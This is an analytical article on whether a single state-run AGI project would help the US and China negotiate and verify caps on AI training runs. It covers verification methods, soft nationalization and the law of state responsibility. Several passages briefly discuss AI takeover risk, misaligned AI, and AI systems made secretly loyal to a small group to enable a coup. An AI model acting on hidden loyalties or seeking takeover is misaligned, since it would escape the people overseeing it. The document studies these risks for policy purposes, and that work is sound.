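# A single national AGI project as a counterpart for international AI agreements

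## What a national AGI project is and how agreements are checked

A single national AGI project is one program, owned or directly run by a state, that does all of that country's frontier AI development. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. No country has such a project as of December 2026. The idea comes up in debates about how rival powers, above all the United States and China, might agree to limit dangerous AI. Some people argue that a government could negotiate with and check on a rival's single state program more easily than many private companies. The history of chemical, biological and nuclear arms control is relevant to that argument because inspectors have dealt with both commercial plants and secret state programs.

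People set the threshold for AGI at different levels. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, defines it as the point when AI matches human capabilities. This does not specify which humans, at which tasks, or whether a system that can do most office work but cannot run a laboratory would count. A frontier developer, which is easier to define, is an organisation that trains the most capable AI models of its time.

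A country has a single national AGI project if the state owns or runs the program and nobody else in the country is working at the frontier. If the US government took over OpenAI but left Google and Anthropic alone, it would meet only the first condition, because a rival country would still face several American frontier developers.

### From reporting rules to ownership

Governments can take a good deal of control over AI companies before they own them. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, treats seizing a company as the far end of a continuum of government control. Short of that, the important questions are who holds a model, who may release it and who gets to use it.

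Reporting rules are at the mild end of government control. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to give the government safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such rules let officials see what a company is doing but give them no power to stop it.

A government can go further and require companies to get its permission. It can license large training runs, restrict who may use a model, or forbid a company to publish its weights, the learned numbers that in effect are the model. American officials have already done something similar without a licensing law. By June 2026 they had directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, because they believed users could get around its safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too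 limited to justify the restriction. The Cairo Review took the episode as evidence that nobody had settled who has the authority to hold back a finished model.

With still more state control, a company keeps its shareholders but does much of its work for the state. It runs classified development and gives officials a say over how it allocates computing capacity, and in return it gets priority for chips and electricity. Defence contractors operate roughly this way. The range of arrangements from reporting requirements to this point is commonly called soft nationalization, meaning that the state controls private developers through reporting, procurement, licensing or security rules without owning them. The Cairo Review judged that soft nationalization was under way in the United States and that the contractor model was more likely than a takeover, which would raise questions of compensation,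 liability and constitutional law that nobody could resolve quickly.

Shareholdings do not fit neatly on this line. The US government already holds stakes in Intel and IBM, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the leading AI companies. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, pointed out that no legal mechanism for this exists. By the autumn Trump had ruled out nationalizing the leading labs. Asked about taking shares instead, he said "I might. Maybe I could do that," as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had reportedly offered 5% in July. For an international agreement, the power to order a lab to stop a training run matters more than share ownership, and a list of shareholders is a poor guide to who has that power. A 5% stake does not confer it, and a licensing office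 can have it without owning any shares.

### Who builds frontier AI in late 2026

In the United States, private companies develop frontier AI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and SpaceX through its AI division. Two of them went public this year. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, the largest initial public offering in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Private ownership of American frontier development has therefore been widening, even as the government becomes more involved in it. The government is a customer of these firms and, since an executive order of June 2026, has tested their models early on a voluntary basis. Anthropic has also placed engineers inside the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service.

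China's best-known developers are private companies too. DeepSeek is the clearest case because its ownership changed twice in 2026. In June it raised about 50 billion yuan, its first outside money. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in around 20 billion yuan himself, although many had expected a state semiconductor fund to lead the round. Jiang read his investment as a way to keep control of the firm's direction. At that time, its competitors Zhipu AI and MiniMax had stock market values of $95 billion and $17.7 billion, and investors valued Moonshot AI at $30 billion.

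A second and larger round followed in November. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. The new investors together hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a joint vehicle, according to registration records reported in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, supplied about 7.7% of the money, which gives it a little over 1% of DeepSeek. China Telecom, also state-owned, invested too, as did internet companies, a battery maker and venture funds. On these figures, the state money in DeepSeek does not amount to a controlling stake.

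Beijing influences AI developers mostly in other ways. Developers must register their models, and officials can use cybersecurity reviews, data rules, government purchasing, the allocation of computing power and administrative instructions. The Cairo Review calls this state steering and argues that a government with so many means of control has less reason to seize a firm, particularly when doing so might drive away the researchers who make it valuable. The Chinese state therefore has more control over its developers than Washington has over American ones, but this does not put Chinese labs closer to the military. The same essay found no evidence that Chinese labs were deeply involved in military work, while the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies were already using American models.

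### The steps of an agreement

Most arms control agreements that anyone checks go through the same steps. To illustrate them, suppose two rival countries, A and B, agree that nobody on their territory will use more than 10^26 operations (additions or multiplications) to train an AI model.

The agreement starts from this limit on computing power because people can count computing power, although the worry is about what the model can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses a training threshold as its worked case and describes it as a proxy, chosen partly because the science of AI safety is too immature to support a better one. The cap translates fairly directly into hardware. If a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations in a day. A run at the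 cap then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which could be 29,000 chips for 100 days or half as many for twice as long. A and B could still disagree about many details, such as whether later fine-tuning counts towards the total. They would also need to revisit the cap, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations.

Next, each side makes a declaration, a formal list of the sites, materials or activities that the agreement covers. Country A might list every data centre with more than a certain number of AI chips, the number of chips in each, and the large training runs it has carried out. The list is useful even if A cheats, because any omission that Country B later discovers is evidence of a breach. If B finds 10,000 chips in a warehouse that A left out, A has breached its duty to declare, and B does not need to show what the chips were computing.

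B then watches from outside, without asking permission. Satellites can photograph a large building and its power lines, customs records can show where chips went, and intelligence agencies have their own sources. B mostly cannot tell from this evidence what the chips are doing. The problem is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a forbidden activity from a permitted one. A building full of chips used to answer customers' questions looks much like one full of chips used to train a new model.

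So B will want inspectors inside, to count the chips against the declaration and look at records of how A has used them. A has a legitimate reason to object, and possibly an illegitimate one too. Monitoring close enough to catch cheating may also expose a state to attack or theft, a problem called the transparency–security trade-off. For example, inspectors who can measure a training run may also learn how the model works or where the site is vulnerable. Negotiators have two standard ways to ease this trade-off. One is managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets irrelevant to compliance. A might cover up screens, or let inspectors see the size of a training run but not its code. The other is a national security exemption, a clause that lets a state keep an activity or site outside a rule or an inspection. An exemption protects more secrets than managed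 access, but it also makes cheating easier, because A could do a forbidden training run at an exempt site.

The longest-running inspections of this sort are nuclear. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks are called safeguards.

Someone then has to judge whether A has complied. Inspectors usually find some activity that they cannot account for, and seldom find proof that a forbidden run did or did not take place. Suppose A has declared a site with 50,000 chips, which supply 5 million chip-days in 100 days. A forbidden run needs 2.9 million, so B can rule one out at that site over that period if it is satisfied that at least 2.1 million chip-days, a little over 40%, went to something else. Over a full year the site supplies 18.25 million chip-days, and B has to account for about 84% of them to rule out the same run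 done more slowly. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting, and they did not think it would be easy against a determined state. The main difficulty is that the state could spread a run over several sites.

How much unexplained activity to tolerate is both a political and a technical question. Some treaties leave the decision to each government, while others give an international body a role. Verification is the process, from declaration to judgement, by which one party gains confidence, though not certainty, that another is keeping an agreement. It does not include any response to that judgement.

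If B concludes that A has broken the cap, it will probably start by asking A for an explanation, since a faulty record or a misread rule can look like cheating. After that it might demand another inspection, take the matter to other countries, impose sanctions, or drop the cap itself. Some proposals go much further. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, has countries deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", a name modelled on the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other. B's expected response also affects whether A's promise is credible before any breach happens. A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because breaking it would be difficult or would harm whoever made it. If B would do nothing about a breach, A has less to lose by breaking its promise.

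### Three ways a developer can stand to an agreement

Those steps don't specify who trains the models in country A. A rival needs a counterpart, meaning the body that makes the promise, carries it out and is accountable for breaches. Whether one body does all three depends on the developer's relationship to the government.

In a single national project, the developer is the state. The government that signs the cap also runs the data centres, fills in the declaration and lets the inspectors in. If a training run goes over 10^26 operations, the government itself has broken the agreement and cannot blame a company.

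The developer may instead be a firm under its state's law. Country A signs the agreement, then passes legislation that caps training runs, makes companies report their chips to a ministry and requires them to admit inspectors. This is national implementation, the domestic law by which a state makes its companies and citizens obey a treaty. The counterpart's jobs are then split between the state and the firm. A makes the promise, the firm has to carry it out, and A answers to B if the firm does not. A can be honest and still breach the agreement because a company lied to the ministry or the ministry was not paying attention. Today's American and Chinese developers would be in this position if the talks their governments held in 2026 ever produced a binding cap. Some ambitious proposals also assume many developers rather than one per country. The AI Futures Project, for example, would let dozens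 of companies around the world catch up to the frontier.

Finally, a firm can make a promise that no treaty requires. It might announce that it will not train above the cap and invite outsiders to check. B can take note of the promise but has no treaty right to complain if the firm changes its mind, and the firm's own government may want something different. Anthropic, for example, supplied its models for classified work on the condition that nobody use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 those conditions led to a public confrontation with the Pentagon. They concerned the use of models, not their training, but a private promise to stay under a cap could lead to a similar conflict with the government.

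A developer can be in more than one of these positions at once. A listed company may train its commercial models under ordinary law and build others in a classified program that its government directs and may want to exempt. Rivals also do not have to accept the legal description, and some analysts in China and the United States already see the other country's legally private developers as part of a state project. The Cairo Review reported that Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let private commitments override its security claims, and that American analysts often regard Chinese labs as nationalized in all but name.

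## The argument for one accountable counterpart

Suppose countries A and B each move all their frontier AI work into one state program before they negotiate a cap on training runs. The argument that this would help has five empirical premises, and some could be false while the others are true.

1. Fewer parties make bargaining easier. If A has one developer, its government does not have to settle how several companies will share the burden of the cap, and no company can hold up the deal. The premise is false if governments with many companies in an industry have reached agreements just as easily.
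2. A state controls its own program more fully than it controls firms. An official can order a state laboratory to stop a training run, whereas a company can sue, lobby or hide what it is doing. The way to test this is to compare how well state laboratories and regulated companies have obeyed treaty rules.
3. One program has fewer sites to watch. Inspectors could concentrate on a few large data centres and learn one organisation's records. This would not help much if a program doing the same amount of work needed as many sites, or if the state kept some of them secret.
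4. A rival can hold one chain of command to account. If someone exceeds the cap, B knows who is responsible. It matters here whether states that broke agreements through their own programs admitted it, or managed to hide the breach for years.
5. Rival state programs can deal as equals. Two government laboratories have similar authority and similar secrets, so each can offer the other the access that it receives. Past contacts between rival weapons laboratories are the natural evidence.

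Even if all the premises are true, B could be worse off with a single counterpart. Suppose A has five equally large companies, and each has a 95% chance of staying under the cap in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that all five do is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so B should expect a breach every four or five years. A single state program that was just as reliable would breach the cap once in twenty years on average. But a state program that cheats can use all of A's chips, while a company that cheats has only a fifth of them and four competitors with a commercial reason to report it, so B might prefer the smaller, more frequent breaches. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether a state program would be as reliable as a company.

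The people who proposed an American national project mostly had other reasons for it, usually security or winning a race with China. Several doubted that any agreement with China was possible.

### A project to win a race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wide audience in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In one of the essays, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He did not think this required literal nationalization. He thought the leading labs might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. Dubach checked the forecasts in May 2026 in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found no merger, no trillions of dollars from Congress and no coordinated coalition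 of democracies, although some of the deadlines had not yet passed.

Aschenbrenner thought security alone justified the project. In his view, a private company probably could not protect its models against the full force of Chinese espionage, and only the government could vet researchers thoroughly and defend the data centres. He also worried that competition would stop American labs from coordinating, which they would need to do if they wanted to give up some of their lead to make their systems safe. This is close to the premise that bargaining is easier with fewer parties, but he was writing about American companies dealing with one another.

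Leopold Aschenbrenner had little hope for a safety treaty with China. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he called the idea "fanciful" and contrasted it with the arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals then, but each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have overturned the balance by secretly building more. He thought that a lead of a few months in superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) might overturn it, so each side would be strongly tempted to cheat and would expect the other to cheat too. His alternative, nearly the opposite of two state programs dealing as equals, was to offer China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept limits in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that Washington would not interfere in its affairs.

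The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal in November 2024. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. The commission wanted to give leading AI companies long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. The money could therefore have gone to several competing developers. Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners and described the goal as being the first to achieve AGI. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, urged the incoming Trump administration to pursue "moonshot" programs in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*, also to beat China.

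For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year at the consultancy Gladstone AI studying what such a project would involve, and interviewed more than 100 specialists. Everyone they asked agreed that the United States could not hide a large project from China, because it would use so much energy. Intelligence specialists thought that spreading the computers over several campuses would not work either, because the links between campuses would be too vulnerable. This gives some support to the premise that one program has fewer sites to watch, though Harris and Harris did not draw that conclusion. They expected China to speed up its own work and try to sabotage the American project. A company's cluster of the same size would be just as visible, so state ownership does not make a project easier to find.

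Harris and Harris report evidence both for and against government control. Officials and researchers told them that some labs used policy teams to filter what the government learned and did not let technical staff share their concerns with it. In a state project, officials could question technical staff directly. But most of the energy, defence and national security specialists they consulted, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run the project well from day to day. Harris and Harris expected a public-private partnership that would cost well over $300 billion a year, with private investors sharing in the returns. An order to stop a training run might then still have to go through companies with a financial interest in continuing.

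Harris and Harris also rejected cooperation with China under current conditions. They wrote that no national security professional they had spoken to took the idea seriously, and they cited Russia's violations of a missile treaty and China's unwillingness to discuss its nuclear build-up. They would consider only an agreement that required no trust, such as one based on tamper-proof monitoring hardware inside AI chips. That hardware was years away, and they wanted the project to help develop it.

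### Accountable to whom?

Supporters of a national project want its chain of command to answer to Americans. Aschenbrenner feared that the head of a private company could end up commanding the most powerful weapon in the world. He argued that courts, constitutional limits and generals who refuse illegal orders have kept government power in check for hundreds of years, whereas the AI labs' special governance structures collapsed at their first test.

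Harris and Harris saw much the same danger inside a state project, where a political appointee on a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. They wanted several people to approve major decisions, and they looked to the nuclear chain of command for ideas. They also thought that credible democratic oversight would help persuade other countries to side with the United States, but they had potential allies in mind. A rival wants to know whether the project is keeping a particular promise, and it might not learn that from domestic oversight.

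In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) sets out a design for making such a project answerable in practice, without taking a position on whether it should exist. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block a new training run. Staff would have a formal way to dissent, and either they or the leadership could trigger an emergency pause. The design also includes a geopolitics division to prepare for diplomatic crises and a project to develop ways of verifying international agreements. A program with these features would be better able to stop when its government had promised that it would. Warnings about dangerous capabilities would go to the board, executive branch officials, and internal audit and risk teams, so a rival government would need a separate arrangement to learn about them.

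In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) proposed that the US government take over the two companies if investors lost faith in them. The companies would become something like national laboratories under congressional oversight, and their data centres would operate more like public utilities. Schneier and Sanders hoped to get models that served the public instead of shareholders, and they regarded AGI as a fanciful goal that public labs should drop. Their proposal would not create a single national project, because other private labs could survive, and they did not argue that it would help with treaties. Investors had not lost faith in Anthropic by November, when it made its record share sale.

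### An agreement as the first choice

Some people who think about government-led AI development would much prefer an agreement with China. Marsh ranked four broad plans in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a 2025 guest post for the AI Futures Project. Plan A is an agreement, chiefly between the United States and China, to slow AI development, with each side able to verify the other's compliance. In Plan B, there is no strong agreement, so the US government builds a lead of at least a year over China and then uses that time for research into controlling AI. It also works with willing developers and sabotages the others. Plans C and D leave development to companies. The leading company is somewhat concerned about safety in Plan C and unconcerned in Plan D.

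Marsh thought Plan A was much better than Plan B, and Plan B better than the other two. Marsh's post describes the risk of a takeover by AI or by a small group of people as "at least half as likely" under Plan A as under Plan B. The wording is loose, but Marsh evidently meant that an agreement would cut the risk by at least half. Marsh also thought Plan A was the least likely of the four to happen.

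Plan B is the closest of these plans to a national project, and Marsh gave a reason to think it would make a later agreement harder. Both countries would have spent years producing chips while hiding things from each other, so inspectors would have more chips to find. A strong American project would also give China more reason to want a deal, if China expected to lose the race, but it would give the United States less reason to offer one. Marsh was unsure which effect would be larger.

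The tools that Marsh recommended for Plan A work with private developers. One is a registry of where advanced chips are and who owns them. The US government could probably start it without China's help, because large data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to hide, and it could use existing legal powers to collect information from American companies. The other is equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones, which would take a few thousand vetted installers and auditors to fit and check. Marsh wanted this equipment partly because AI companies would lobby hard against any agreement that made them unplug their chips and lose revenue. That worry supports the premise that a state controls its own program more fully than it controls firms. But Marsh's answer was to make compliance cheaper for the companies, which may be easier than taking them over.

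Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, were even more critical of a national project. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance researchers think AI development is on course for catastrophe. One of their four scenarios is a US National Project, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and gain control over AI development worldwide, a strategy they called extremely dangerous. To succeed, the United States would have to keep its lead, prevent theft and war, and keep control of the AI it built. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the only path without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe begins with an "off switch", meaning the ability to monitor and restrict AI development.

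In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, assessed their letter and recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The government could begin that work with the current developers.

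### The case against centralizing

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson made the most careful attempt to work out the consequences of centralization in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024). They compared the effects of one Western project and several on racing, power concentration and information security. They concluded that the overall effect of centralizing is very unclear, though their tentative best guess was that it would be bad on balance. They did not consider a treaty with China or how anyone would verify one, but much of their analysis is relevant to both.

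Merging the American labs would remove much of the competition between them. Hadshar and Davidson thought this a smaller gain than it looks, because regulation could also restrain that competition, and because companies sometimes compete to look safer or to expose flaws in each other's systems. The effect on the race with China was harder to predict. With all its computing power in one place, the United States might build a longer lead and be able to pause later. But China might respond by centralizing too, or might try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. A project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China would also be politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants the project to carry out an agreement to stop.

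Power concentration was the deciding factor for Hadshar and Davidson. A single project has no domestic competitor with the technical expertise and the incentive to expose misconduct. Its leaders could more easily make its AI systems secretly loyal to a small group, which would increase the risk of a coup. Rules could require the project to share its technology and submit to oversight, but Hadshar and Davidson doubted that such rules would hold once the project was very powerful. A government monopoly can also withdraw access by changing its policy, whereas a company that competes for customers has to keep offering them access to survive.

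They expected one project to be harder to steal from because it would have fewer security systems to defend and more resources for defending them. But it would also be a more attractive target, and if it grew much larger than the separate projects combined, it could have more staff and buildings for a spy to exploit. For the same reason, inspectors would not necessarily find one very large program easier to cover than several smaller ones.

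They acknowledged that they might be wrong if good regulation of private labs is unachievable, or if only a centralized project can keep its models safe from theft. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, below 10%. Someone with a much higher estimate could accept more concentration of power in exchange for less racing. They did not accept Aschenbrenner's view that a government project is inevitable. For instance, if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, the market can support a second developer, and the government can get heavily involved through contracts without merging the labs.

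Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons in many of these proposals. Nuclear command is an awkward model of accountability because the US president alone can decide to launch. Gibbons noted that most Americans are uncomfortable with this and that members of Congress have tried to limit it. Harris and Harris pointed out that authority to launch has in some circumstances passed to base commanders, but that would hardly help a rival know who is responsible. Gibbons also emphasised that AI does harm differently. A nuclear weapon does harm when someone with authority launches it, whereas a company can release a model that many strangers then misuse. A rival that reached an agreement with the one body that trains models would still have to worry about everyone who uses them.

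The historian Adam Tooze objected to the comparison on other grounds in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's 'Manhattan Project'", 2026). He wrote that AI came out of the private sector, from the same commercial and technical thinking that produced search engines and advertising algorithms. A government that wanted a national AGI project would have to take over or shut down an existing industry, which the Manhattan Project did not have to do.

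In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposed both government ownership of AI companies and softer arrangements such as equity stakes. He argued that markets discover which ideas work by letting firms try them, and that if the government part-owned AI companies, officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support. He also saw a danger to free speech. For the risks of AI, he preferred regulation that applies to everyone. People who want an international agreement to slow AI down may not mind if a state project innovates slowly. But Thierer's objection still matters for whether any country would centralize, because a government that agreed with him would expect to fall behind if it created a national project and its rival did not.

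### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides have argued little about whether fewer parties or sites would make an agreement easier to reach and check. They disagree mainly about the other premises.

Aschenbrenner and the Forethought researchers Hadshar and Davidson disagree about whether a government can restrain private developers by law. Aschenbrenner thought regulation would be too slow for a crisis that changed from week to week, which he expected to be more like fighting a war than running a regulatory agency. Hadshar and Davidson thought it fairly feasible to regulate the harmful effects of racing between Western labs. If they are right, a government can promise that its companies will obey a cap and mostly keep that promise, so a state project adds little. If Aschenbrenner is right, B has good reason to distrust any agreement that depends on A's companies.

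They also disagree about what would prevent misconduct by a powerful project. Aschenbrenner relied on the institutions that control the military, and Hadshar and Davidson on competitors who understand the technology well enough to notice it. Neither safeguard is ideal for a rival country. A Congress that funded a project to beat China might be reluctant to punish it for breaking an agreement with China. A competing company might well report a breach, at least to its own government, but under a single national project there would be no such company.

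Whether rival programs could deal as equals depends on when an agreement becomes possible. Aschenbrenner would wait until the United States was sure of winning, and Harris and Harris would wait for technology that makes trust unnecessary. Marsh wanted negotiators to start as soon as possible with a modest deal, in which the two countries would be open with each other about AI progress and check each other's large data centres. Hadshar and Davidson feared that an American national project would prompt China to create one too. Each country would then have a similar state program to negotiate with, but the programs would exist because the two countries were racing.

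## Who signs and who is bound

Companies cannot sign treaties. If the United States and China agreed to cap training runs, each would deal with one signatory, whether the other country had one frontier developer or five. So if a national project makes an agreement easier to reach, it does so within each country, where it might help the government get domestic consent for the deal or make developers obey it afterwards.

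### How a state answers for its companies

The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in 2001, in its articles on *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. Courts and governments treat most of the articles as existing law, although the articles are not a treaty. Under these rules, a state is responsible for what its organs do in their official capacity, even when an official disobeys instructions. A national project run by a ministry would be one of these organs. If its director secretly trained a model above the cap, the state would have broken the agreement, even if the government had forbidden the run.

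A state is not usually responsible for what a private company does. The main exceptions are when the company exercises governmental powers, when it acts on the state's instructions or under its control, and when the state later adopts the conduct as its own. The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). It found that the United States had trained, equipped and financed the contra rebels, but it did not attribute their abuses to the United States because nobody had shown that it directed the operations in which they happened. By that standard, the state would still not be responsible for much of what AI companies do under soft nationalization. Buying shares would not change this, since state ownership of a company is not enough by itself to make the state responsible for the company's conduct, according to the commission's commentary.

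A government can breach its international obligations by failing to stop the acts of private people. When students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not attribute the initial attack to Iran, but it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy and for then endorsing the occupation.

Negotiators can avoid most of these difficulties by wording the agreement carefully. Suppose countries A and B promise that nobody on their territory will use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A is then in breach whenever a company exceeds the cap, however hard A tried to prevent it. If they promise only to take reasonable measures to prevent this, A can defend itself by pointing to its licensing office and audits. Under the stricter wording, B can hold A's government as accountable for a private company as for a state laboratory, though the company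 may be less likely to obey that government.

Space law has a precedent in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty (1967), which makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space" whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which in the early 1960s wanted only states to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to allow companies. It requires governments to authorize and continually supervise their private operators. Russia therefore does not need an agreement with SpaceX about its rockets, because the United States is responsible for them, but no treaty makes the United States responsible for SpaceX's AI division in the same way.

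Supervision under Article VI has sometimes failed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission refused to let the start-up Swarm Technologies operate four very small satellites, because it doubted that anyone could track them reliably. Swarm launched them anyway, on an Indian rocket in January 2018, and later paid a $900,000 penalty. A similar penalty for an illegal training run would do little to reassure a rival, because the company would already have the model.

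Governments usually get companies to obey a treaty by passing national laws, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must do for their chemical industries. A government can sign a treaty and then fail at this step. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom police had not told of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush wanted state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that American courts could not enforce the judgment without a law from Congress, and that the president could not impose it alone. Texas executed one of the 51 that August, which put the United States in breach even though its president had tried to comply. A cap on training runs could fail in the same way if Congress never wrote it into law. One advantage of government ownership is that the president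 could order a federal laboratory to observe the cap without waiting for Congress.

### What ownership adds to the bargaining

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with foreign governments at one level and with people at home, whose approval they need, at the other. That approval might be a formal vote or just an industry's decision not to fight the agreement. A country's win-set is all the possible international agreements that would get approval at home. Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

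Suppose A and B are bargaining over the size of the cap, in units of 10^26 operations. Left to itself, A's government would accept any cap from 1 to 20, and B would accept any cap from 1 to 8, so they could settle anywhere from 1 to 8. Now suppose A has three AI companies, each with enough support in the legislature to block ratification. Because of the models they plan to train next, the companies reject any cap below 5, 7 and 10 respectively. A's win-set shrinks to caps from 10 to 20, which B will not accept, so there is no deal.

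The bottom of A's win-set is the highest of these minimums, max(1, 5, 7, 10) = 10. Removing the two more flexible companies would not lower it, because the company that insists on 10 would remain. This weakens the claim that fewer parties make bargaining easier, because the effect depends on which parties are removed. The number of parties matters more when a deal has several terms. One company may object to the cap and another to inspectors in its data centres, and each objection rules out a different group of agreements.

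At best, taking over all three companies would end their managers' power to block a deal and return A's win-set to 1 to 20. But A could also leave all three in private hands and compensate the company that insists on 10, perhaps with government contracts. A's win-set would then start at 7, and a cap of 7 or 8 would be possible. Putnam called such compensation a side-payment.

However, A might not want a larger win-set. Putnam noted that a negotiator who can get few deals approved at home is in a stronger position abroad, provided that some deal is still possible. If A's companies will block any cap below 7, A's negotiator can truthfully tell B that they would block a cap of 2. But if A has a state project that accepts any order, B can hold out for 2. A's nationalization would therefore help B more than A, at least if A wanted a loose cap.

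State agencies can also block agreements. A national project would probably train models for the armed forces and intelligence services, giving them their own reasons to resist a tight cap. If A's defence ministry wanted a model that needed 12 units and could persuade the legislature to reject anything lower, A's win-set would start at 12, which is worse than the 10 that the companies insisted on.

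In 1978 the federal government owned both of the laboratories that designed American nuclear weapons, but their directors still lobbied against a treaty the president was negotiating. Jimmy Carter was seeking a comprehensive test ban with the Soviet Union and Britain, and the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore told him that the United States needed tests to keep its warheads reliable. Harold Agnew, who ran Los Alamos, later said that they had turned Carter around. He may have overstated their influence, because the talks had other problems and relations with Moscow were getting worse.

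Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government deliberately breaks its word, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot deliver because people at home refuse to cooperate. The Medellín case was involuntary. Government ownership should make involuntary defection rarer, because fewer people outside the government would have to cooperate, but it does nothing to stop a government that decides to cheat.

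### How far governments can direct their firms now

Two disputes in 2026 tested Washington's control over Anthropic, a private developer. In the first, the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) objected to the company's two conditions for supplying its models. An essay in the Cairo Review described this as a dispute over who defines acceptable use. A developer may want its model to follow the developer's values, while a military customer may think that a supplier should have no veto over lawful operations. The essay predicted that the government would become less patient as it came to depend on such models, and might then use its purchasing power, export controls or the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

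The Pentagon was trying to get more use out of Anthropic's models. An international cap would require the government to make a company do less, and it has less power to do that as a customer. It can cancel its contracts, but a company with plenty of commercial revenue could keep training.

The restriction on Fable 5 came closer to what a treaty would need, because officials held back a model that Anthropic considered ready for the public. According to the Cairo Review, the cloud provider Amazon Web Services had reportedly alerted officials to the weakness in the model's safeguards. The government did not provide evidence or specifics. The June executive order had rejected licensing and set the period for voluntary early testing at 30 days. Cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised the decision together.

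The episode does not show that the US government could enforce a cap on training. Fable 5 was a finished product, so someone could cut off its users. A training run may have no outside users, and officials would have to know about it before they could stop it. Amazon's role does suggest a practical way to enforce a cap. If frontier developers rely on a few cloud companies, a law requiring those companies to report and stop runs above the cap would constrain several developers at once.

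Beijing has more ways to direct its developers, several of them through computing power. The agency that oversees China's largest state-owned companies is pushing them to invest in computing power, and the Cairo Review also pointed to language in the current five-year plan about computing leases, model evaluation, and national monitoring and dispatch. A system that allocates computing power could in principle also deny it to a forbidden training run. The essay predicted that in a crisis Beijing would tighten licensing, demand access to models and ration computing power before it seized any company. The risk of driving away researchers might worry a government less if it had promised to slow down than if it wanted to win the race.

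Neither government can easily control what its companies do abroad. In November the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions to cover overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese company that trained a model in a third country would not break a rule that covered only Chinese territory. Negotiators could instead copy the Outer Space Treaty and make each state responsible for national activities wherever they take place, but Beijing would then have to supervise computers that it does not control.

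### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and discussed AI alongside trade, chips and Taiwan. In September the two governments held a dialogue on AI within their regular trade talks for the first time, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Both men already led the trade negotiations.

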